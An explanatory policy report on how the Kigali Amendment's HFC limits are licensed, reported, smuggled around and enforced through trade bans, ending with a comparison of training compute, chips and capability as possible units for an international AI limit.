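No outside body routinely checks whether a system meets the treaty's requirements, because a party only has to report that it has one. The Multilateral Fund sometimes examines licensing when it verifies consumption in the countries it pays, but it selects only 20 per cent of those that use small amounts. Mali reported its system in July 2024 but still consumed more than four times its limit that year. Cabo Verde, also among the 167, reported 108,546 tonnes for 2024 against a limit of 38,791, and had not answered the Secretariat's two letters about this when the committee met.

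These weaknesses date back to at least 2007, when the parties listed measures that governments could consider in decision XIX/12, including quotas, a permit for each shipment, checks on goods in transit and limits on disposable containers. EIA wants the parties to make measures like these minimum requirements and to review national systems periodically.

There is a reasonable case against requiring every country to use licensing software. Saint Vincent's entire limit would cover fewer than 1,800 ten-kilogram cylinders of HFC-134a, which a careful official could track in a spreadsheet. The same case does not apply to requiring a permit for each shipment, because permits are easiest to manage where there are few shipments.

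The parties have not agreed on even modest changes. In November 2025 they postponed discussion of stronger institutions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). They resumed it in Kigali in November 2026, with proposals on licensing, data reporting and illegal trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on a decision, or even on extra tools that countries could use voluntarily. They will continue the discussion in 2027.

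### The annual report

Each government reports annual data under Article 7 of the Protocol. The forms are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* and cover imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with non-parties and emissions of HFC-23. Governments enter tonnes of gas rather than tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and list new gas separately from recovered and reclaimed gas. They also list feedstock and exempt uses separately.

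The import form on the Secretariat's web page wrongly lists HFC-143a as an ingredient of R-407A and R-407C, two common refrigerants that contain HFC-134a. This is probably a slip, since the names are so similar, but HFC-143a has three times the GWP. An official who used the form to split R-407C into its components would count a tonne of it as 3,355 tonnes CO2-equivalent instead of 1,774. Entering the blend by name should avoid the problem.

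Reports are due by 30 September of the following year, and the parties encourage governments to send them by the end of June. In 2023 nearly 18 per cent of parties missed the September deadline, the worst result in ten years, according to EIA. Most reports arrive eventually, and by mid-July 2026 every party except Armenia had reported for 2024 and 113 had already reported for 2025.

Many apparent breaches turn out to be mistakes in the data. Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia had seemed to exceed a limit, mostly for 2024, but sent the Secretariat corrected figures. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco were in compliance once the parties had revised the two countries' baselines. A reported figure that is too low attracts no attention, because it makes the country appear to be under its limit.

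Outsiders can't check much of the data themselves. EIA complains that the Secretariat publishes a single HFC total for each country, in CO2-equivalent, so a reader can't tell whether a country consumed 10 tonnes of HFC-23 or about 100 tonnes of HFC-134a. The Multilateral Fund publishes tonnages for each substance and sector for developing countries, but nothing similar exists for developed ones.

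### Comparing exports with imports

The exporting and importing countries should both record every legal shipment, so the Ozone Secretariat can check one record against the other. Article 7 does not require governments to name their trading partners, but the parties have requested this in later decisions. For 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of their exports, while importing countries named the source of only 72 per cent of their imports, according to the Secretariat. These figures cover all the chemicals under the Protocol, not only HFCs.

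In May 2026 the Secretariat sent the export data to the 161 destination countries. It also offered the import data to the 71 countries that importers had named as suppliers, and 25 of them asked for it.

Suppose exporters report sending 100 tonnes of HFC-134a to a country that recorded only 60 tonnes of imports. Some of the gas may have left in December and arrived in January, or gone on to a third country. One government may have listed a blend by name and the other by its components. If none of this explains the difference, 40 tonnes entered without a record. That is 57,200 tonnes CO2-equivalent, more than twice Saint Vincent's annual limit.

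Exporters' data are good for finding imports that a government missed, while importers' data are more useful for finding secret production, because a company that hides its output is unlikely to declare its exports. But importers' data have the largest gaps. According to EIA, between 79 and 87 countries have failed to name their suppliers each year since 2019.

These comparisons come long after the gas has arrived. Governments can also check in advance through iPIC, a voluntary online system that lets an official in the exporting country ask the importing country about a planned shipment. According to a UN Environment Programme text on the trade site Refindustry, 112 countries and the EU use it.

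The Secretariat will also rely on trade reports to enforce the suspension of North Korea's HCFC trade, and it will tell the committee if any report shows new trade. The suspension probably makes little difference to the country's supply, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs there after 2021.

### Smuggling

Comparing records works only if both countries know what crossed the border. EIA finds that HFC smugglers use the same methods as earlier smugglers of CFCs and HCFCs. They hide the gas, declare it as something else, mislabel the cylinders, or divert goods supposedly passing through a country.

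Comparing import and export records can suggest the wrong country when goods are in transit. If smugglers unload a container in one country when its papers name another as the destination, the records will show gas missing from the second country and no discrepancy for the country that received it.

Labels are hard to check without testing the gas. In 2012, Thai customs officers in Bangkok seized HCFCs in disposable cylinders labelled as HFC-134a. No treaty limited trade in HFCs at the time. There are now more substance names that could appear on a false label, as developing countries reported using eight HCFCs in 2013 and 58 HFCs and HFC blends in 2023.

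Disposable cylinders suit smugglers because nobody has to return them to a supplier. They also waste gas, because a used one still holds about 3 to 5 per cent of its original contents, by EIA's estimate, and most of that escapes after disposal. For a cylinder that held ten kilograms of HFC-134a, the leftover gas is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.7 tonnes of CO2. The EU, Canada, Australia, Türkiye and India have banned these cylinders. The EU has found that a ban must also ensure that people return refillable cylinders, because otherwise they throw those away too.

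EIA estimated in 2025 that smugglers can make a profit of more than €20,000 per tonne of HFCs in the EU, or over €200 for a ten-kilogram cylinder. Estimates of the quantity smuggled are less certain. In 2022 the European industry suggested that illegal gas could make up as much as 30 per cent of the market, but its members sell legal gas and have an interest in tougher enforcement. A 2019 survey by the regional government of Hessen, in Germany, is more independent but covers only one gas in one region. It found that about 25 per cent of the HFC-134a in car repair shops was illegal, and that 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether their gas came under a quota.

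Those buyers had no easy way to find out, because a quota normally controls the import and not later sales. Germany changed its law in 2021 so that everyone in the supply chain must have documents linking their HFCs to a quota. Authorities can also use tax law, as Romania's anti-fraud authority did in March 2025 when it prosecuted two companies over about €2 million in losses from refrigerant sold without proper taxes. A tax case can be easier to prove than smuggling, since investigators may not need to show how the gas entered the country.

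Smuggled gas isn't counted in a country's consumption, so a government with a poorly guarded border can comply on paper while its people use far more than the limit. The Implementation Committee would have no reason to act, because it treats illegal trade as a breach only when a non-party is involved. Countries don't have to report smuggling, and few cases reach the Secretariat. Customs authorities reported 115 per cent more seizures in the latest Operation Demeter, an international enforcement campaign, than in the one before, but the increase could be due to more smuggling or more searching.

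### HFC-23

Import licences can't do much about HFC-23, the by-product that chemical plants must destroy "to the extent practicable", because most of it is never imported or exported. Scientists can check the overall result by calculating world emissions from changes in the amount of the gas in the air.

The two sets of figures differ widely. The table uses data from *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which TEAP wrote with help from atmospheric scientists. The estimates for other sources come from several recent years.

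| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Generated in HCFC and HFC plants, 2024 | 23,809 |
| Emissions that governments reported from these plants, 2024 | 1,003 |
| Estimated emissions from other known sources | 500–2,500 |
| All known emissions | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions calculated from air measurements, 2024 | 13,000–15,000 |

That leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year that nobody can explain, equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is almost as much as the HFC consumption that the United Arab Emirates reported for 2024. The Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) estimated the gap in earlier years at 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes for 2022 and 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023.

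TEAP found no other known source large enough to explain the gap, and the uncertainty in the air measurements is too small to explain it. The Panel therefore questions whether countries' reports cover all the emissions. According to those reports, the plants release about 4 per cent of the HFC-23 they generate. If the missing 10,000 tonnes came from the same plants, the true figure would be about 46 per cent. But reporting HFC-23 generation is voluntary, and some countries with HCFC-22 plants don't do it, so plants missing from the data could account for part of the gap.

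The reports don't show which country is responsible. China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes, an average of 41 tonnes from each of its 23 plants. The United States reported an average of about 6 tonnes per plant from ten plants, the EU less than half a tonne per plant from four, and India zero. TEAP could not fully explain why emissions per plant differ so much. China's higher figure is not evidence of concealment, because a country hiding its emissions would report less.

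Some plants have apparently cut their emissions to almost nothing. Mexico reported 129 tonnes in 2021 and less than a kilogram in 2024, and Argentina's emissions fell from 33 tonnes to zero. World emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019 and have also fallen, but they stayed at about 14,000 tonnes from 2022 to 2024.

The rules make the missing gas hard to trace. A government must report emissions from each plant, but it can leave out how much HFC-23 the plant generated, captured and destroyed. Without those figures, an inspector can't check whether the amounts add up, and a report of 10 tonnes could come from a plant that generated 20 tonnes or 2,000. TEAP also can't be confident that all countries calculate emissions in the same way. Because "to the extent practicable" sets no numerical limit, even an accurate report of high emissions would not prove a breach.

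The parties' decision of November 2026 probably won't change this. According to the Ozone Secretariat's summary, the decision calls for more work by the Scientific Assessment Panel and for voluntary sharing of data, including any analysis of how HFC-23 forms and escapes. The summary doesn't mention any new duty to report how much HFC-23 each plant generates.

More measuring stations would help, because a world total can't show where the gas comes from. The Multilateral Fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and another $1.8 million to help run three stations planned under a separate trust fund. But at the same meeting in November, the parties could not agree on operating arrangements for countries that might host new stations, and adopted no decision.

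## Trade with countries outside the amendment

From 1 January 2033, countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the HFC limits. Until then, they can trade with those countries as long as they license and report the shipments.

The two bans are in new paragraphs of Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. In the Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment, they have a separate start date and a separate threshold of 70 ratifications. The European Union's ratification does not count in addition to its members'. There have been 176 ratifications so far, so the threshold has been met and only the start date still matters.

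Ratification takes effect after 90 days, so a government that wants no interruption in trade has to ratify by 3 October 2032. A government that ratified on 1 December would not be bound until 1 March 2033. It could argue that it had already agreed to the limits in December and was no longer a non-party, but exporters might not want to rely on that argument.

### Who counts as an outsider

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with a "State not Party to this Protocol" covers more than states outside the Protocol, which every UN member state has joined. Under paragraph 9 of Article 4, the phrase also includes, for each chemical, any state that has not agreed to the control measures in effect for that chemical. Jamaica, for example, has accepted the limits on HCFCs but not those on HFCs. In 2033 other countries will still be able to sell Jamaica a little HCFC-22 for repairs, but no HFC-32.

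As an exception, paragraph 8 lets the Meeting of the Parties allow trade with a non-party if it finds that the country fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to prove it. To qualify, Jamaica would have to report its HFC consumption for 2020–22, so that the parties could work out a baseline, and then stay under 90 per cent of that baseline. It would also have to comply with Article 4 itself by banning its own HFC trade with other non-parties.

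That is nearly everything a member has to do, and members can also get money from the Multilateral Fund for doing it. The exception therefore mainly helps a government that is willing to comply but can't get ratification through its parliament. Four countries that had not ratified had set up licensing systems for HFCs by late 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), so they already have part of what they would need to qualify.

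### Technology, subsidies and products

Article 4 also restricts help for HFC production in outside countries. Under paragraph 5, parties must discourage "to the fullest practicable extent" the export to such countries of technology for making or using the controlled chemicals. Paragraph 6 forbids new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help them produce the chemicals. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment that contains, recovers, recycles or destroys the chemicals, or that helps to develop alternatives. These paragraphs will apply to HFCs from 2033.

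A government's export bank could not then insure the sale of an HFC-32 plant to Iran, but it could insure the sale of a factory for propane air conditioners. A private company might still sell Iran the HFC-32 plant without state support, because governments would only have to discourage such exports, not ban them.

The amendment does not ban imports of products that contain HFCs from non-parties. For CFCs, the parties banned imports of listed products from non-parties, including refrigerators, aerosols and car air conditioners. Under the amendment, a factory in a non-party could fill 100,000 air conditioners with a kilogram of R-410A each and sell them to parties. No limit would cover the 208,750 tonnes CO2-equivalent of gas inside, because the non-party has no limit and importing countries don't count gas in finished machines.

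The factory's need for HFCs narrows this gap. China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States make most of the world's HFCs. All of them have joined the amendment, and after 2032 none may export HFCs to countries outside it. The factory would then need HFCs made in its own country or in another country outside the amendment, or smuggled ones.

The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A customs officer cannot easily tell how a finished circuit board was cleaned.

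### How exports to outsiders count before 2033

Countries normally subtract exports when calculating their consumption, but since 1993 Article 3 of the Protocol has barred them from subtracting exports to "non-Parties". For HFCs, the effect of this rule before 2033 depends on whether a country outside the amendment, such as Jamaica, counts as a non-Party under Article 3.

Suppose a European factory makes 100 tonnes of HFC-134a and sells all of it to Jamaica. The sale adds nothing to the EU's consumption if the EU can subtract the export, but 143,000 tonnes CO2-equivalent if it can't.

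The EU can probably subtract its HFC exports to Jamaica when it calculates its consumption. Paragraph 9's wider definition of a non-party applies only "for the purposes of" Article 4, and in the ordinary sense Jamaica is a party to the Protocol. It would also be odd to penalise exporters for trade that the negotiators deliberately allowed until 2033. The Ozone Secretariat's reporting supports the same reading. In July 2026 it reported that it had detected no trade with non-parties for 2024 or 2025, although 29 parties to the Protocol were still outside the amendment in October 2025 and some of them must have been importing HFCs. This evidence is indirect, because the Secretariat may have been checking for banned trade, not deciding how to calculate consumption.

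If the EU does subtract the export, the gas doesn't count towards any country's consumption limit. It still counts towards the EU's production limit, so the amount parties can supply to non-parties is limited even before the ban.

### What a trade ban is for

A trade ban is meant to stop production from moving to countries outside the amendment. Without one, a company whose government was tightening its HFC limits could build a plant in a country with no limits and ship the gas to any member with room in its import quota. Total production would then fall by less than members' cuts, and the outside country would gain jobs and exports by staying out.

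A ban also makes staying out more expensive, and the added cost depends on how many other countries have joined. Suppose a country has ten trading partners, trade with each is worth $10 million a year to it, and complying with the treaty would cost it $30 million a year. If it joins, it loses its trade with partners outside the treaty, and if it stays out, it loses its trade with partners that have joined.

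| Partners that have joined | Annual cost of joining ($ million) | Annual cost of staying out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 + 100 = 130 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 60 |
| 7 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 |

Once seven of its trading partners have joined, joining costs the country less than staying out. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so membership can spread without further persuasion. With fewer than seven, the ban discourages joining, because the few countries that join early lose trade with those outside. Without a ban, staying out costs nothing, so the country never has a financial reason to join.

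Aid reduces the number of partners that must join before the country does. If a fund paid $20 million of the compliance cost, the country would join after six partners instead of seven. The number rises if the country has other customers and suppliers. If it could replace half of any trade it lost, it would wait until nine partners had joined.

This is why negotiators might want a minimum number of ratifications before a ban starts. Seventy is about a third of the Protocol's parties, but which countries have joined matters more than how many. A ban among 70 countries that included the main producers would put far more pressure on outsiders than one among 70 small importers.

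### Did trade bans fill the Montreal Protocol?

The original bans on CFC imports began in 1990, and those on exports in 1993. Almost every country later joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the bans were a large part of the reason, because they created a tipping point like the one in the example. Duncan Brack, a British policy researcher who studied the Protocol's trade measures in the 1990s, also concluded that the bans had helped to bring countries in.

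Circumstances favoured the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls the threat of these restrictions a significant incentive to join and comply. It cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals at the time. With so few suppliers, a country that stayed out and made no CFCs could expect to run short once the producing countries had joined.

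But the Stimson Center also calls the promise of money and technology a critical factor. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. Help with the cost of conversion attracted China, and India had worried about depending on rich countries for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both the import ban and the Fund were in place, so the dates fit either explanation.

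Cheaper substitutes also helped. Chemical companies opposed controls until they saw that controls were coming, then began to develop alternatives. These lowered the cost of joining for all countries, including those that didn't care about the trade ban.

The effects of the trade bans and the aid are hard to separate statistically. A clean test would need some reluctant countries that faced the bans without being offered aid, and others that were offered aid without facing the bans. Developing countries faced the bans and were offered aid at nearly the same time. Developed countries got no aid, but most of them had wanted the treaty anyway. A threat that works also leaves little evidence, because the countries it persuades are never penalised. The bans probably did matter, especially for countries that relied on imports, but nobody has shown that they would have been enough without the aid.

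### The HCFC ban as a test

The parties later took the same approach to HCFCs in the Beijing Amendment of 1999, which banned HCFC trade with countries that had not accepted the controls, starting in 2004. Because paragraph 9 refers to controls "in effect", the parties had to decide how to treat developing countries, which had no HCFC limits yet. They eventually agreed to treat these countries as parties until their HCFC freeze began in 2013.

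The Montreal Protocol's *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists 192 parties as having ratified the Beijing Amendment by 25 October 2013. A year later, 196 had ratified it, leaving only Mauritania, which has since ratified it too.

The timing suggests that the ban helped to bring in the last few countries, but this is weak evidence because the freeze began in the same year and developing countries were also seeking money for their HCFC phase-outs. The figures do show that a treaty can have a trade ban, with a long delay for developing countries, and still attract nearly every country.

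Countries that accept controls do not always comply with them. Kazakhstan has accepted the HCFC controls, but in 2017 it needed a revised plan to return to compliance in stages. The plan set its HCFC limit for 2025 at zero, apart from a few permitted uses, and by July 2026 it had not reported its figures for that year. Whatever led Kazakhstan to accept the HCFC controls has not yet led it to join the Kigali Amendment, whose ban on HFC trade with non-parties is still six years away.

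The HFC trade ban won't need a special delay for developing countries, because all four timetables will be running by 2033 and Group 2's first cut comes in 2032. This may be why the negotiators chose 2033, although neither the amendment nor the accompanying decision gives a reason.

### World trade law

The usual legal objection to the ban is that it conflicts with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. WTO members have to treat each other equally and may not normally prohibit imports or exports. Jamaica, for example, could complain that other countries refuse to sell it the same HFC-32 they sell to Barbados.

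Exceptions in WTO law seem to cover the ban on trade with non-parties. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also permits measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the country restricts its own production or consumption at the same time. Parties to the Kigali Amendment do this, so the ban is not a disguised way to protect unlimited production at home.

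A country relying on Article XX must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp imports meant to protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. It accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had made a real effort to reach an agreement with the rest. The HFC ban compares well on this point because governments negotiated for seven years, any party to the Protocol can ratify the result, and paragraph 8 allows trade with non-parties that comply.

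Countries outside the Kigali Amendment have also agreed to bans on trade with non-parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that 197 parties have ratified all the earlier amendments. Those amendments contain paragraph 9 and several such bans, so a country that now objected in principle would be objecting to a rule it had applied to others.

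No government has challenged the Protocol's trade bans at the WTO, which is reassuring, but it also means the WTO has not ruled on whether they are legal. A country at war that had lost its refrigerant supply might have a more sympathetic case than earlier non-parties. Some likely complainants, such as Iran, are not WTO members and could not bring a case.

### Who is still outside

allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026) names the 22 parties that had not ratified by 18 November 2026. The table arranges them by the timetable each would follow.

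| Timetable | Still outside |
|---|---|
| Developing countries, Group 1 | Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Jamaica, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Yemen |
| Developing countries, Group 2 | Iran, Iraq, Qatar |
| Most developed countries | Monaco, Ukraine |
| Five former Soviet states | Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
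| Under discussion | State of Palestine |

The State of Palestine has asked for developing-country status, which would give it access to the Multilateral Fund. In November 2025 the parties postponed the question for a year at Palestine's request.

The amendment's members represent over 92 per cent of the world's population, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so the countries outside it are a small part of the problem. Many of them have more urgent concerns than refrigerants. Yemen told the 2025 meeting that it wanted to ratify but couldn't at present, and referred to a coup. Afghanistan, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan and Ukraine have all had wars or changes of power since 2016. Iraq's absence is harder to explain, since it offered at the same meeting to serve as a regional hub for training and sharing knowledge about the treaty.

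A trade ban can persuade a government that is hesitating to ratify because of the cost, but Yemen has no government able to ratify. The ban would still cut off Yemen's legal imports of HFCs from 2033. The exception for non-parties that comply won't help much, because a country at war is unlikely to have the consumption records needed to qualify.

### What the delay to 2033 gains and loses

If the ban had started with the rest of the amendment in 2019, members would have had to stop buying HFCs from China, by far the largest producer, which did not ratify until 2021. They would also have had to stop trading HFCs with India and the United States. Most of the trade would have been with countries outside the amendment, so joining early would have been very expensive. The delay let countries ratify when they were ready without losing their suppliers.

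Membership has grown well without a trade ban in force. Seven more parties ratified between early November 2025 and mid-November 2026. At that rate the remaining 22 would all join by about the start of 2030, though the last ones will probably take longer. This is some evidence that a treaty can attract members without an active trade ban. But governments have known since 2016 that the ban was coming, and those that ratified early may have taken it into account.

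In the short term, the delay does little harm where the countries outside the amendment are developing ones. Jamaica would have been under a freeze since 2024 if it had joined, but the freeze changes little for most Group 1 members. The four developed countries outside the amendment gain more. Ukraine, for example, would be limited to 60 per cent of its baseline now and 30 per cent from 2029 if it joined.

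Waiting also makes it harder to join. The timetables follow the calendar, not the date of ratification, so a country that joins at the last moment gets no transition period. If Ukraine ratified in October 2032, it would go from no limit to 30 per cent of its baseline in 2033 and 20 per cent in 2034. It would also have to reconstruct its HFC imports for 2011 to 2013. A ban that had started in, for example, 2025 would have put pressure on Ukraine and Kazakhstan to join while their limits were still at 60 and 65 per cent. It would also have caused much less disruption than a ban in 2019, because China, India and the United States had all joined by 2025, though negotiators in 2016 couldn't have known that.

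### North Korea's suspension

The parties can also stop trade with one of their own members. In November 2025, they stopped trade in HCFCs with North Korea under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

North Korea joined the Protocol in 1995 and ratified the Kigali Amendment in September 2017, earlier than most countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. The Multilateral Fund had approved $23.6 million to help it comply. Its compliance problem was with HCFCs, which it both produces and consumes.

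| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits |
| 2020 | It stayed within the limits of a new plan to return to compliance by 2023; the parties warned it of possible trade measures |
| 2021 | It exceeded the plan's limits |
| 2022 | It stayed within them |
| 2023 | It exceeded them again; the parties issued a second warning |
| 2024 | It exceeded the treaty's own limits; the parties issued a third warning |
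| 2025 | The parties suspended its HCFC trade |

The warnings followed the parties' list of responses to breaches. Item A is help, such as money or technical advice, item B is a formal caution, and item C is the suspension of particular rights under the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Implementation Committee asked North Korea five times for an explanation and a revised plan. A North Korean representative came to the committee's meeting in mid-2025 but did not bring the information. The committee then told North Korea that it would recommend item C, and made the recommendation when North Korea did not answer.

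The suspension lasts until North Korea's reported data show that the country complies and the committee recommends lifting the suspension, or until the parties decide otherwise.

In December 2025 North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. It said its plan had depended on renewed aid with equipment and technology, which had never come. In July 2026 a member of its mission to Thailand told the Ozone Secretariat that the country could not return to compliance because UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the technical and financial assistance it was due as a developing country.

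This point has some merit. UN agencies had been helping North Korea phase out HCFCs, and they confirmed that the sanctions had ended all of that work. A developing country accepts the Protocol's limits partly in return for aid, and other countries had stopped North Korea's aid for reasons unrelated to refrigerants. The Secretariat replied that lifting sanctions was outside its mandate.

Yet North Korea kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 without the aid. The plan did not explicitly mention the sanctions, and the country raised the sanctions with the Secretariat only after years of requests. If it had explained the problem in 2022, the committee could have considered a different plan instead of a penalty.

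The committee's response in July was mild. It urged North Korea to set up a reliable communication channel, and asked the Secretariat to look for an intermediary if no adequate reply came within 60 days. It also asked for a summary of how the sanctions would affect a new plan, and for advice on whether an online workshop was feasible. One member suggested mediation by a country with better contacts. The Secretariat said the committee may collect information inside a country that invites it, but had never done so as far as the Secretariat's representative knew.

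North Korea had not reported its 2025 data by then, so the committee had no basis for recommending an end to the suspension. The Ozone Secretariat does not list an end to the suspension among the main outcomes of the November 2026 meeting, so it presumably continues.

North Korea already had no reported HCFC imports and can keep making its own. It may lose some export income, since a few countries reported small imports from it in 2025. The same trade penalty would be much harsher for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which depends on imported gas for repairs.

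### How the penalty differs from the rule on outsiders

A suspended member and an outsider both lose trade, but for different reasons and on different terms.

| | Rule on outsiders | Suspension of a member |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The country has not accepted the limits | The country accepted the limits and broke them |
| Start | Automatic, on 1 January 2033 for HFCs | A decision by the Meeting of the Parties |
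| Trade covered | Every chemical whose controls the country has not accepted | The chemicals named in the decision |
| How the country ends it | It ratifies, or shows that it complies | Its data show that it complies |

North Korea can therefore still buy and sell HFCs, because the decision covers only HCFCs and the country has accepted the HFC limits.

Until 2033, a member that breaks its HFC limit could lose its HFC trade, while an outsider with no limit can buy as much as it likes from any member willing to sell. A government that doubts its ability to comply therefore has a reason to delay ratifying. Existing members have less reason to leave, because the Protocol provides for withdrawal from the treaty as a whole, which would expose them to the older trade bans as well.

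So far the parties have been slow to use the penalty. They imposed it on North Korea six years after its 2019 breach, and only after three warnings. Tajikistan is at an earlier stage of the same process for HFCs. It consumed 457,613 tonnes CO2-equivalent in 2023, against a limit of 424,270, and almost the same amount in 2024. The parties cautioned it in November 2025 and asked for a plan by the end of March 2026. It had not sent one by July, and the committee gave it until 15 September. If the parties took as long as they did with North Korea, they would suspend Tajikistan's HFC trade in 2029. They have to stop trading HFCs with Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan in 2033 if those two are still outside the amendment.

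## What an international AI limit would count, and from what starting level

The HFC rules all depend on one unit, the tonne of CO2-equivalent, and on each country's baseline in that unit. An international limit on AI would also need a unit and a starting level. As of early December 2026, governments have agreed on neither, and no treaty limits AI computing power or capabilities.

Existing commitments are weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but it doesn't cap anything.

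### Three things a treaty could count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

A treaty could also count the chips themselves. Chips differ in speed, so proposals convert them to "H100-equivalents", with a chip twice as fast as an H100 counting as two.

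Capability is what the model can do. Developers measure it with tests, or with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

| Unit | A proposed limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | Each training run |
| Installed chips | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Each group of chips |
| Capability | A perplexity limit, with no figure yet | Each model |

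None of these limits applies to a country's total, as the HFC limits do.

### What makes a good unit

Judging by the HFC rules, a unit for an AI limit should pass four tests. It should track the harm, as a tonne of HFC-134a does by causing the same warming wherever it leaks. Officials should be able to add it up, so that a government can total its imports and allow more of one gas by cutting another. It should be hard to game. The HFC rules are weak here, because they don't count gas inside finished machines or gas used as feedstock. Finally, outsiders should be able to check it. The Ozone Secretariat can compare one country's exports with another's imports, but it has no such cross-check for HFC-23 emissions, where reports and air measurements disagree most.

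### Training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed limits on training compute. Its draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to stop anyone building superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

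The treaty's thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and its drafters consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would ban training a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing AI.

Other proposals are far more permissive. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan for limiting AI, uses a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in its example, a thousand times as much, so agreeing to count FLOP would settle only a small part of the argument.

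Training compute is a loose measure of harm. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his argument that a rule with only SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most other developers'.

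backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Such agreements assume that dangerous training needs clusters of chips too large to hide. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest might have used more. The disclosure is a bigger problem for high limits than for low ones. A cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed all the Claude models that McCandlish described, while a cap of 10²⁴ would have stopped any that took more than a hundredth of the SB 53 threshold.

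A country's total training FLOP is easy to add up but is a poor measure of danger. Totals work for HFCs because ten factories that each leak a tonne of HFC-134a cause the same warming as one that leaks ten tonnes. But ten models trained with 10²³ FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 10²⁴, which is a good reason to cap each training run instead of a country's annual total.

However, a cap on each run encourages developers to split the work between runs. A developer can train a large model and then use its output to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes counting the large model's compute towards the small one's total. Under its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer that spent 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the large model and 2 × 10²⁶ on the small one would be 10% over.

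The same rules leave out trial models that people examine and discard. A developer could run trials that together used ten times the limit, then apply what it had learned to a single run just under the limit. Counting every trial would close this gap, but a failed experiment done in good faith would then use up much of the developer's allowance.

Training compute is hard for outsiders to check. AI companies usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated how much it used. Inspectors would need to see the developer's records or monitor its chips.

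### Chips

Chips are easier to find because frontier training takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and specialised. Scher and colleagues therefore use a chip limit to enforce their compute limit. In the 2026 version of their paper, they propose banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At the speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would start, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring rule but would need years to break the ban. Hidden clusters that worked together over the internet would be a bigger threat. The next sections discuss how a treaty could track chips.

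Counting chips measures harm less directly than counting training compute. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, so a limit on chips alone would restrict both. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check what the chips are doing, which would allow more of the harmless uses but require giving inspectors much closer access.

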